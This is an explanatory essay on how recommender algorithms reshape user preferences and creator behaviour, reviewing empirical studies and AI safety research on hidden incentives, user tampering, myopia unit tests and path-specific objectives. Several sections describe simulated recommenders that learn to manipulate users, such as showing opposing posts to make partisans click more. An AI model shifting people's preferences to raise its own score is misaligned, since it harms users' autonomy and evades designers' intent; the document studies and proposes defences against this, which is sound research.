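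Under the old rule, each of the 100 creators had 1% of the feed. Just after the change, an outrage creator has 1.8% and a calm one 0.9%. However many creators have already switched to outrage, each of them gets twice the space of a calm creator, so those who remain calm have a reason to switch too. If all 100 eventually switched, each would have 1% again, and creators as a group would be no better off than before.

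The constant switching rate is a simplification. Some creators would refuse to switch to outrage, and others would be bad at it. A crowded genre also becomes less profitable in the creator game, so the actual number who switch might level off well below 100.

Large experiments on real feeds face the same difficulty as the firm's first test. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which an Indian video platform with about 200 million users replaced personalised feeds with randomly picked posts for 2 million of them. The other 99% kept the old feed, so creators had almost no reason to change what they filmed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that what participants see in such experiments depends largely on people who still use the unmodified algorithm.

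### Users who train their recommender

Users can also adapt to a recommender without any change in their tastes. A woman who enjoys a silly song may skip it because she doesn't want a week of silly songs. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this "strategization" in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They contrast a naive user, who responds to each item in whatever way gives her the most enjoyment now, with a strategic user, who tries to get the most enjoyment over the whole series of recommendations, based on beliefs about the algorithm that may be wrong.

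Suppose Marta comes across a dance video worth 1 to her. She believes watching it would fill her next ten recommendations with dance videos, worth only 0.2 each because she would soon tire of them. If she skips it, she expects ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. Watching would give her 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, and skipping would give her 10 × 0.5 = 5. So she skips it, and the app records a lack of interest in a video she would have liked.

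To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a fixed collection, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in recommendations. The researchers varied only what they told participants. They promised half of them personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new.

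People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard that listening time mattered. People who had heard neither fell in between. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to give the algorithm more data on their tastes. People over 35 also changed their behaviour in response to both kinds of information.

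Participants who were told that an algorithm tracked the like button may have pressed it just to be helpful. Against this explanation, Cen and colleagues point out that nobody told participants the player recorded clicks on its other controls, yet those who expected recommendations made 6.9 more of these clicks. Each participant also heard only one version of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

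But one result fits the theory less well. If people were steering their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have had the largest effect on people who expected recommendations from it. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people already assume likes count most and use the like button more whenever the outcome matters to them. Another possibility is that the promise of recommendations made people more attentive.

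The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% gave answers that clearly described doing so. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, with results that varied widely between runs, and the question itself suggested examples. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others browsed privately or kept several YouTube accounts. One left videos playing in an empty room so that the software couldn't infer their preferences.

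Such behaviour corrupts the data from which a platform infers preferences. Inferring preferences from clicks assumes that a person who likes an item the same amount will respond to it the same way, whichever algorithm recommended it. If people are trying to steer their recommendations, a like can mean "I enjoyed this" or "show me this artist's other songs", and they may skip a song they enjoy. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. Users may prefer the new algorithm, or they may like its suggestions less and be pressing the button more often to change what it recommends.

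Steering also makes an induced preference shift harder to detect. If Marta stops finishing workout videos in April, she may have lost interest in exercise, or she may still love it but think the app shows her too many workout videos. A platform can make this harder to untangle by explaining its ranking. In the experiment, telling people one thing about what the algorithm tracked changed how often they used the buttons. When X published its ranking weights in August 2026, users could see which of their actions count most. Any later rise in replies could therefore reflect a change in what people enjoy or in what they think a reply will get them.

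The experiment can't show how common or effective steering is on real services, where people have to guess how the software works. Cen and colleagues did not test whether steering improves anyone's recommendations. It might well, and the data would then be a poor record of users' preferences but still useful for giving them what they want.

### YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending videos that "could misinform users in harmful ways", along with what it called borderline content. The videos stayed on the site, so anyone could still link to them from other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people on Twitter and Reddit then shared fewer of them.

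The researchers collected a public sample of 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from the four months on either side of the announcement, and extracted the links to YouTube. YouTube did not say which videos it had demoted, so they used four groups as stand-ins:

- 6,752 videos that earlier researchers' software had labelled as conspiracy content, and which YouTube had begun to recommend less.
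- About 86,000 videos, on any subject, from 80 channels that often posted conspiracy content.
- About 41,000 videos from politically extreme channels known as the Alternative Influence Network.
- About 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels, which served as a control group.

They then used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend before an event forwards and compares it with what happened. This method measures any sudden jump at the event and any gradual change in slope after it. The model also accounted for the total number of YouTube links each day and the number of links to the same group the day before.

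After the announcement, links to the conspiracy videos fell by an average of about 0.7% a day on both Twitter and Reddit. Links to the politically extreme channels fell by about 0.3% a day. Links to mainstream news videos increased on both platforms. These results fit the idea that demoting a video on one site reduces its spread on others.

However, sharing of videos from channels that often posted conspiracy content showed no downward trend on either platform, and on Reddit it jumped by about 16% after the announcement. Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations. The channels may have adapted by deleting or hiding the videos most likely to be penalized and making tamer ones. Many of the conspiracy videos had disappeared or become private by the time the researchers looked for them. Alternatively, YouTube's software may have replaced the conspiracy videos in its recommendations with the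 most similar videos it was still allowed to recommend, which often came from the same channels. Only the first explanation involves a change in creators' behaviour. The data cannot distinguish between the two, and both may be true.

The study has no randomly chosen control group, so other events could explain its results. Interest in conspiracy videos may have been fading anyway, or Twitter and Reddit may have suppressed links to them. The timing is also weak evidence that YouTube's change caused the drops, because YouTube introduced it gradually, and links to the conspiracy videos dropped in April while links to the extreme channels dropped in May. The control group is imperfect too, because mainstream news may have gained from the slots that the demoted videos lost. The researchers counted links, not views, and had no data from Facebook.

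The conspiracy list may exaggerate the decline because the earlier researchers compiled it from videos that YouTube was recommending between October 2018 and February 2020. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list. People usually share a video most when it is new, so links to the videos on an ageing list would fall even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as ever. The lists based on channels included new uploads, which may partly explain why links to conspiracy channels did not fall as much.

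Deleting material can push it to other sites. In May 2020, YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a film with false claims about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Buntain and colleagues found that links to the original stopped almost immediately, but Twitter users kept sharing new copies for the rest of the month, along with a version on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. They suggest that demoting the film instead might have avoided this, though nobody can test that.

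### Documented and conjectured effects beyond the platform

A fall in links on Twitter isn't necessarily a third-order effect as defined earlier, even though it happens outside YouTube. Fewer people may have shared the videos because fewer saw them on YouTube, without any response from creators. If the conspiracy channels gained on Reddit because they had made tamer videos, that would be a third-order effect, but so far this explanation is a plausible conjecture.

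There is some statistical evidence that firms or their customers moved between platforms after Facebook's 2018 change. *Impact of Engagement Allocation Across Social Platform Modalities on E-Commerce Performance* (2025) reports that changes in platform policy, including Facebook's, significantly affected how engagement with online retailers was divided among platforms for firms that had relied heavily on the platform that changed its policy. Firms that had relied on it less showed no significant change, so a general trend in online marketing is an unlikely explanation.

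The evidence for an effect on politics is testimony. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform. This would be a third-order effect of some importance, because a party's programme reaches people who have never used Facebook. But the documents do not name the parties, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report which positions changed or whether any voter or law changed as a result. The parties' statements are documented, but the claim that Facebook's ranking made national politics more extreme is a conjecture based on them.

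Events outside a platform can change what it shows its users. In August 2021, Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Hagey and Horwitz connect this to user surveys and to criticism of how protesters had used Facebook before the riot at the US Capitol that January. The documents do not establish whether the 2018 ranking change had contributed to the riot, which would complete a loop from the platform to outside events and back to its users.

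Researchers can sometimes trace how a change spreads from one group of people to another when it begins with a sudden outside event. On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court banned X. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) uses the ban to study academics outside Brazil, whom it did not directly affect. The study tracked 239,917 of them from two weeks before the decision to 30 days after it. It compared how quickly they moved to another platform depending on whether they followed no Brazilian accounts, one to three, or at least four. If those with more Brazilian contacts moved sooner, the likely reason is that the people they followed had left. As its title indicates, the study attributes migration to simple contagion, in which contact with one person who has moved can be enough to prompt a move. This migration began with a court order, though, and a change in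 ranking gives people a much weaker reason to leave.

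## Hiding the influence from the recommender by design

One proposed remedy for these indirect effects is to design the recommender so that changing its users does not improve its score. Rewarding good changes and penalizing bad ones would instead require someone to specify which preferences people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls that an unenviable task and favors giving the system no incentive to manipulate preferences. Engineers have tried to do this by making recommenders myopic, so that later effects don't count toward their score, and by scoring them as if the user had never changed.

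### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use four words for a learning system's incentive to behave in a certain way:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would raise the score.
- It is **hidden** if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is **revealed** if the system would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training.
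- It is **pursued** if the system actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news app predicts which articles people will click, and moderate readers are harder to predict than partisan ones. The app then has an incentive to drive moderates away, because its accuracy would rise if they left. Training that rewards only the next prediction may keep this incentive hidden from the app. A different training method could reveal it, but the app might still not act on it if it could not learn which articles put moderates off.

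A firm that sees no manipulation therefore can't conclude that the incentive is absent. A larger model or a new training method might lead the recommender to manipulate users, even with the same goal.

### Two unit tests for myopia

In programming, a unit test is a small check of a single property. Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests for myopia, simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In both, the learner has the option of doing worse now to do better later, and it passes if it doesn't take that option.

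In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for the current round is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's last guess for y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly 0. Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ therefore adds about 0.25 to the current penalty on average and removes σ² from the next one. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both has an average penalty of 2 per round, while one that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ makes y₁ predictable and lowers its average penalty to about 1.25.

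The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers told the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes by defecting. (Cooperation sounds like the good outcome, but here it stands for what a recommender does when it gives up a click on a soup video today to create a workout fan for next month.)

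Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests.

### How selection reveals the incentive

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The learners were as myopic as before, but they now often failed both tests, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

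The outer loop scored each learner on the last round of an interval. A learner that had cooperated throughout earned 0 in that round, while one that had defected throughout earned −0.5. Selection therefore favoured learners whose earlier moves led to a higher reward in that round, even though no learner gave any weight to future rewards.

A longer horizon can't explain why learners also failed when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. In an example adapted from theirs, five learners cooperate and earn 0 each until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5. One round later both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still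 earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing the defectors.

Even without an outer loop, setting a learner's horizon to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. The researchers tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and gave future rewards a weight of zero. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly defected after defecting and cooperated after cooperating, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it went on cooperating most of the time. This happened only from a particular starting point; without it, the learner always ended up defecting.

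### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners through separate copies of the environment, one step at a time. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals. Ten learners with an interval of one round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

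The remedy did not work in the researchers' simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers assumed that seeing an article on a topic always makes that type of user more interested in the topic, and that users who like their recommendations use the service more. They tested whether the training method affects how much recommendations change users.

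With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Adding context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the change.

Farquhar and colleagues offer two reasons. A learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also become different from one another, so each swap gives a learner users whom other learners have changed. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, swapping at first slowed learning, which reduced the change in preferences. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences changed more than they would have without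 swapping.

### User tampering

Many firms have moved away from myopic recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated what a recommender with a long horizon might learn. The recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and received a reward for each click. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other.

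Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan. In their simulation, each one raised the user's chance of clicking posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

The recommender, trained by Q-learning, treated left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-wing and centrist content to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more eager to see. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with partisan users who had not been part of the training.

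This can increase total clicks, as an example with a made-up figure shows. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 5% of its current value. Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Eight right-wing posts would get only 0.8 clicks but would raise her chance from 0.40 to about 0.59, so the 22 left-wing posts after them would get about 13, for a total of 13.8.

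Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The recommender could not influence the centrist user and showed that user centrist posts, so its treatment of the partisans seems to depend on its ability to change their preferences.

Similar rewards went to a much simpler rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever had done best. A firm might therefore lose little reward by giving up tampering, at least in this simulation. But training repeatedly led to the tampering policy, even though it earned little more than the simple rule. The simulation can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders do this, because the users' growing partisanship was an assumption built into it. In the experiments on a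 copy of YouTube, slanted recommendations barely changed people's attitudes.

Going back to a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who at first rates each conspiracy video at −100. One such video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates later ones at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon removes that incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create others. For example, a system that ignores next month has an incentive to show a misleading headline that gets a click today, because it doesn't count the trust the app will lose next month.

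### A recommender that serves the uninfluenced user

A firm can keep the recommender's long horizon and change what it rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this approach with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show which variables affect which. A diagram contains a decision (here, which posts to show), a score (the clicks) and other variables, such as the user's opinions.

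They define an instrumental control incentive as an incentive to influence a variable as a means of raising the score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. An ordinary recommender's diagram has one:

posts shown → user's influenced opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still influence her opinions, but the reward doesn't depend on those changes, so the recommender gains nothing by causing them. It still has to find posts that she would have liked before her opinions changed.

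A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, gives an example of what this prevents. An app suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the session ends when the user declines one. She has a 50% chance of accepting any cat post. She has only a 40% chance of accepting a first panda post, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she accepts every later one. Suggesting only cats gets 0.97 clicks on average and suggesting only pandas gets 2, so an ordinary recommender that plans over the whole session shows pandas. Everitt and colleagues' recommender calculates as if her chance of accepting each panda post stayed at 40%. That gives an average of only 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

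The design depends on a model of the original user, which is hard to get. The model must predict what she would click if earlier posts had not changed her, but most click records come from people who have already seen thousands of posts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if a firm trains the model on past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations would also change the predicted clicks. The training data could then bring back the incentive to influence people. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The same Alignment Forum commenter objects that learning from one post per user would leave very little data and might make the recommendations much worse.

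The model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own. A recommender tied to her old preferences would still show her little about politics. Carroll and colleagues call a related problem "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the firm records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

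Refreshing the model more often would only partly help. If Marta's app recorded her tastes again every month, each new record would include any changes the app had caused the month before, and the firm would treat those changed tastes as her original ones. To avoid this, the firm would have to separate the changes the app caused from those that would have happened anyway.

### Path-specific objectives

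Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea to other things that a system should not use as a means to an end. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (it is hard to write down a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily do harm through it). A person's political beliefs are one example. The price of an asset is another, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

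Their diagram divides the world at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a remaining part, S, for which designers can safely set rewards. The system's action affects both, each affects the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through Z. To compute it, the designers choose a default action and estimate how Z would have developed after it. They then score each possible action as follows:

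score of an action = expected reward if the system takes the action but Z develops as it would have after the default

For Marta's app, Z might be her tastes and S the number of times she opens the app. The app would get credit for good recommendations that made her open it more often. If showing her workouts made her like them more, the app would get no credit for the extra viewing that resulted.

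Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how Z would have developed. Designers can simulate the user under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how tastes usually change, or hold her tastes fixed at their starting values, as Everitt and colleagues' frozen user model does. All three remove the incentive, but they differ in how realistic the imagined user is.

A toy example shows how the resulting system behaves. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

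An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and collects a reward of 10. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and scored every action as if the person stayed on the path. Under that scoring the short path is always blocked, so the agent takes the long one and collects 1. The agent still responds to what actually happens, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged the person by accident and then took the short path, for an average reward of 1.43.

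Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with 20 copies of the environment, 2,000 steps, and selection every ten steps. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty, reasoning that a service may try to win people over by being good. The method changed only the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders.

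Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with the simulated trusted policy slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But users' interests still drifted, as they did even when a recommender picked articles at random, because seeing any article made these users like its topic more.

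The score is difficult to estimate outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step. Nobody can observe Marta using the app as much as she does after seeing the workouts while having the tastes she would have had without them. A firm would have to model that combination, so its estimate would depend on the model's assumptions.

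### Influence without an incentive

The main objection to this approach is that removing the incentive prevents only the changes the recommender would have been trained to cause, and leaves the side effects of ordinary recommendations. In the news simulation, an accurate recommender made people's interests drift faster just by showing them the same topics often. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying case, in which a recommender that served someone's original preferences perfectly would still radicalise him, because the content that best fits his present outlook also happens to be radicalising.

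Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a third property, stability: actions not aimed at the delicate part of the world are unlikely to harm it. They compare a part that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions. But no number of good examples can prove that something is stable, because a single bad one is enough to show that it isn't.

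Side effects can also look just like manipulation. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, consider a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may overrate the sword and buy it. A designer could score the game as if the player's opinion of the swords had not changed. But losing also teaches the player about the game, and the score still rewards purchases that result from this learning. If the two kinds of change tend to occur together, a system that selects opponents who teach players may also select opponents who mislead them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier account of the frozen user model, similarly warns that an incentive on one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another.

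*Agent Incentives* accepted in reply that a variable with no control incentive can still be influenced, and added "instrumental" to the name of its concept to make that clear. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the reply allowed, because the system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

A system that ignores its effects on people also can't prevent them. Suppose the agent in the ice-cream world could take either of two equally long paths, and on one of them it would knock someone into the river. It would have no reason to prefer the other path. Similarly, a recommender that gives no weight to Marta's tastes has no reason to change course when its suggestions make her miserable about her body, unless some other part of its score reflects this.

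Defenders of the approach reply that this indifference is deliberate. A recommender rewarded for protecting people's preferences would have an incentive to control them, and its designers would have to decide which preferences to protect. Krueger and colleagues add that people also change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence or a sound argument, and that a system built to preserve preferences might interfere with those changes. These are reasons not to build a recommender that protects its users' preferences, but they don't make the side effects harmless. The case for indifference is strong where accidental influence is weak, but nobody has measured that influence for most of what recommenders show.

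The diagrams also include only the influences their designers put in them. Suppose a firm applies a path-specific objective to users' tastes but leaves creators out of the diagram. The recommender favours some creators, others imitate them, and the new videos change what users like. The score would not reflect this change. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a recommender made up of several models, in which only those representing other parties, such as creators, would plan ahead. But a model that planned ahead on behalf of cooks would do better if more people came to like soup, so representing creators might bring back the incentive to change users.

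### Selection by the firm

A firm also has outer loops of its own. Its staff build several versions of a recommender, compare them in A/B tests (experiments that give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users) and launch the most successful one. Suppose the firm tests two myopic versions for eight weeks. Version A gets 100 clicks per user every week. Version B shows more workouts than people want and gets 98 in the first week, but some of its users come to like workouts, and by the eighth week it gets 106. If the firm bases its decision on clicks in the eighth week, it launches version B. The firm has then selected the version that changed its users, even though neither version gave any weight to the future.

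This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results in simulated learners, not companies. Their learners failed most often in large populations with frequent selection. The effect should be weaker in a firm, which usually compares a few versions over several weeks. But a firm repeats the process for years, and its staff can look for profitable changes on purpose. Facebook's leadership, for example, judged proposed changes to its feed partly by their effect on the company's engagement measure.

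A firm could use an equivalent of context swapping by reassigning users to different versions of the recommender every day, so that no version benefited for long from the changes it caused in them. The firm would then no longer be able to see how each version affects people over several weeks, including any harm.

Path-specific objectives face the same problem at launch. In the ice-cream world, the agent that leaves the person alone earns 1 and the agent that barges earns 10, so a test based on actual rewards would pick the one that barges. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the news simulation by using their restricted score in the outer loop. A firm that wanted the same protection would have to choose between versions by the clicks each would have earned if its users had not changed, which it can estimate but cannot observe.

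## Estimating and penalising preference shifts before deployment

A firm that scores its recommender as if users had not changed must first estimate what their preferences would have been without that change. Path-specific objectives leave this estimate to the designer, but in 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed making it from a platform's ordinary logs. Before deploying a new policy, a firm would predict how the policy would change users' preferences and compare the predicted changes with ones it considers safe. It could then penalise the difference when training the policy.

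### The user model and the choice rule

Their model represents items and users as matching lists of numbers and calculates an item's value to a user in the same way as in the creator game. The researchers treat this value as the user's engagement with the item. At each step, the recommender shows her a selection of items, called a slate, and she picks one. Her preferences may then change before the next step.

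The firm can see slates and choices but not preferences, so it needs an assumption that links them. Carroll and colleagues use a standard rule from economics, the conditional logit model:

probability of choosing an item ∝ (item's share of the slate) × e^(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently the user picks what she values most. Suppose half of a slate is soup videos worth 1 to her and the other half is golf videos worth 0. She picks soup 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4.

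The firm has to supply this rule, including β, before it looks at the data. Otherwise it can't tell whether a user who often picks golf likes golf or prefers soup and chooses carelessly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this ambiguity exists.

### Learning how preferences change

The firm can train a neural network on past slates and choices to learn how preferences change, instead of assuming it. From each user's history, the network estimates her preferences at the next step. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions match users' actual picks.

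To try out a new policy, the firm uses the network to simulate users. It takes a user's history, estimates her next preferences, lets the new policy choose a slate, and draws a simulated choice. It then adds the slate and choice to the history and repeats for as many steps as it wants to forecast. The firm averages many runs to predict how the policy would change users without exposing them to it.

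But earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in the logs. If Marta's history begins after a year of workout videos, a forecast that starts today treats her current taste as if those videos had not influenced it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second network that infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices. A third network simulates how her preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start. These simulations were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

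### The distance from safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues choose some preference shifts that they trust, which they call safe, and treat a large departure from these as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad shift. They use two kinds of safe shift. In the first, the user keeps her initial preferences. The second is a "natural" shift, ideally the way her preferences would develop if she could take in the whole catalogue with no recommender choosing for her. Since nobody can do that, they substitute the preferences she would develop with a recommender that shows items at random.

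To measure the distance from a safe shift, the method takes the items she would choose under the new policy and values them twice:

distance = Σ (value by the preferences she would then have − value by the safe preferences)

The sum runs over all steps. Suppose Marta starts in January with a preference of 0.9 for soup videos and 0.1 for workouts, and a new policy would reverse these figures by March, while a random feed would have left her at 0.7 and 0.3. A workout she picks in March under the new policy is worth 0.9 by her preferences at that time, 0.1 by her initial preferences and 0.3 by her natural ones, those she would have had under the random feed. At that step, the distance is 0.8 from her initial preferences and 0.6 from her natural ones.

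The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂:

score = engagement − ν₁ × (distance from initial) − ν₂ × (distance from natural)

Because each distance contains the engagement term, the objective can be rearranged:

score = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

The first term rewards the recommender for giving Marta what she wants now. The second rewards it if her choices would also have suited the preferences she had when she first opened the app, and the third if they would have suited the preferences she would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third, and they report the unweighted sum.

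Marta's workout has a sum of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Suppose another policy would leave her at 0.8 for soup, and she would pick a soup video, with a sum of 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.4. An ordinary long-horizon recommender would select the first policy, which earns 0.9 in engagement instead of 0.8, while the penalised one would select the second.

### The simulated users

Checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users. They represented each preference and item as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her preference, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. The users' initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees.

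The rule for how these users change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Each user expects the most common items in the current slate to make up an even larger share of future slates. If a slate is 60% soup and 40% golf, she expects future slates to be about 77% soup. She then tends to adopt preferences that would make her enjoy the expected items more, although her current preferences carry nine tenths of the weight in that decision.

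The researchers also made β depend on the user's preference, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users near these points choose more consistently than others, so they get more value from what they are shown. If a slate contains equal amounts of every type of item, the choice rule gives a user at 80 degrees an average value of 0.45 per choice and a user at 270 degrees an average of 0.86. A recommender can therefore nearly double a user's engagement by moving her from 80 to 270 degrees. Carroll and colleagues chose this setting so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they say that this won't be true of all real settings.

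Their logs contained 10,000 user histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training the networks and 2,500 for checking them. The networks estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. This held even when the researchers gave them a somewhat wrong β, though larger errors in β made the estimates worse.

Real logs would be harder to learn from. As the paper describes them, the simulated logs came from slates drawn at random, regardless of what a user had picked before. This is effectively a randomised experiment, so any link between the slates and users' later tastes must be caused by the slates. A real feed shows workouts mainly to people who seem to like them, so a link in its logs could also come from tastes they already had. Carroll and colleagues hope that platforms have used enough different policies over the years for a network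 to separate the two. But even many personalised policies don't make recommendations random, so a firm would probably need to randomise some of them first.

### Results

Under a random feed, the users' preferences drifted from 130 degrees mostly towards 80. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender drove them towards 270 instead and concentrated them there. The unpenalised myopic one had a similar but much weaker effect. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users when the researchers trained and scored each recommender with the true rules of change. (The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

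| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the most engagement but the lowest sum. Its users' eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest sum, and its users' preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts.

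Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a firm paid by viewing time. The high sum is also less impressive because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The better evidence is that users' preferences moved less, which the researchers could measure directly because the users were simulated.

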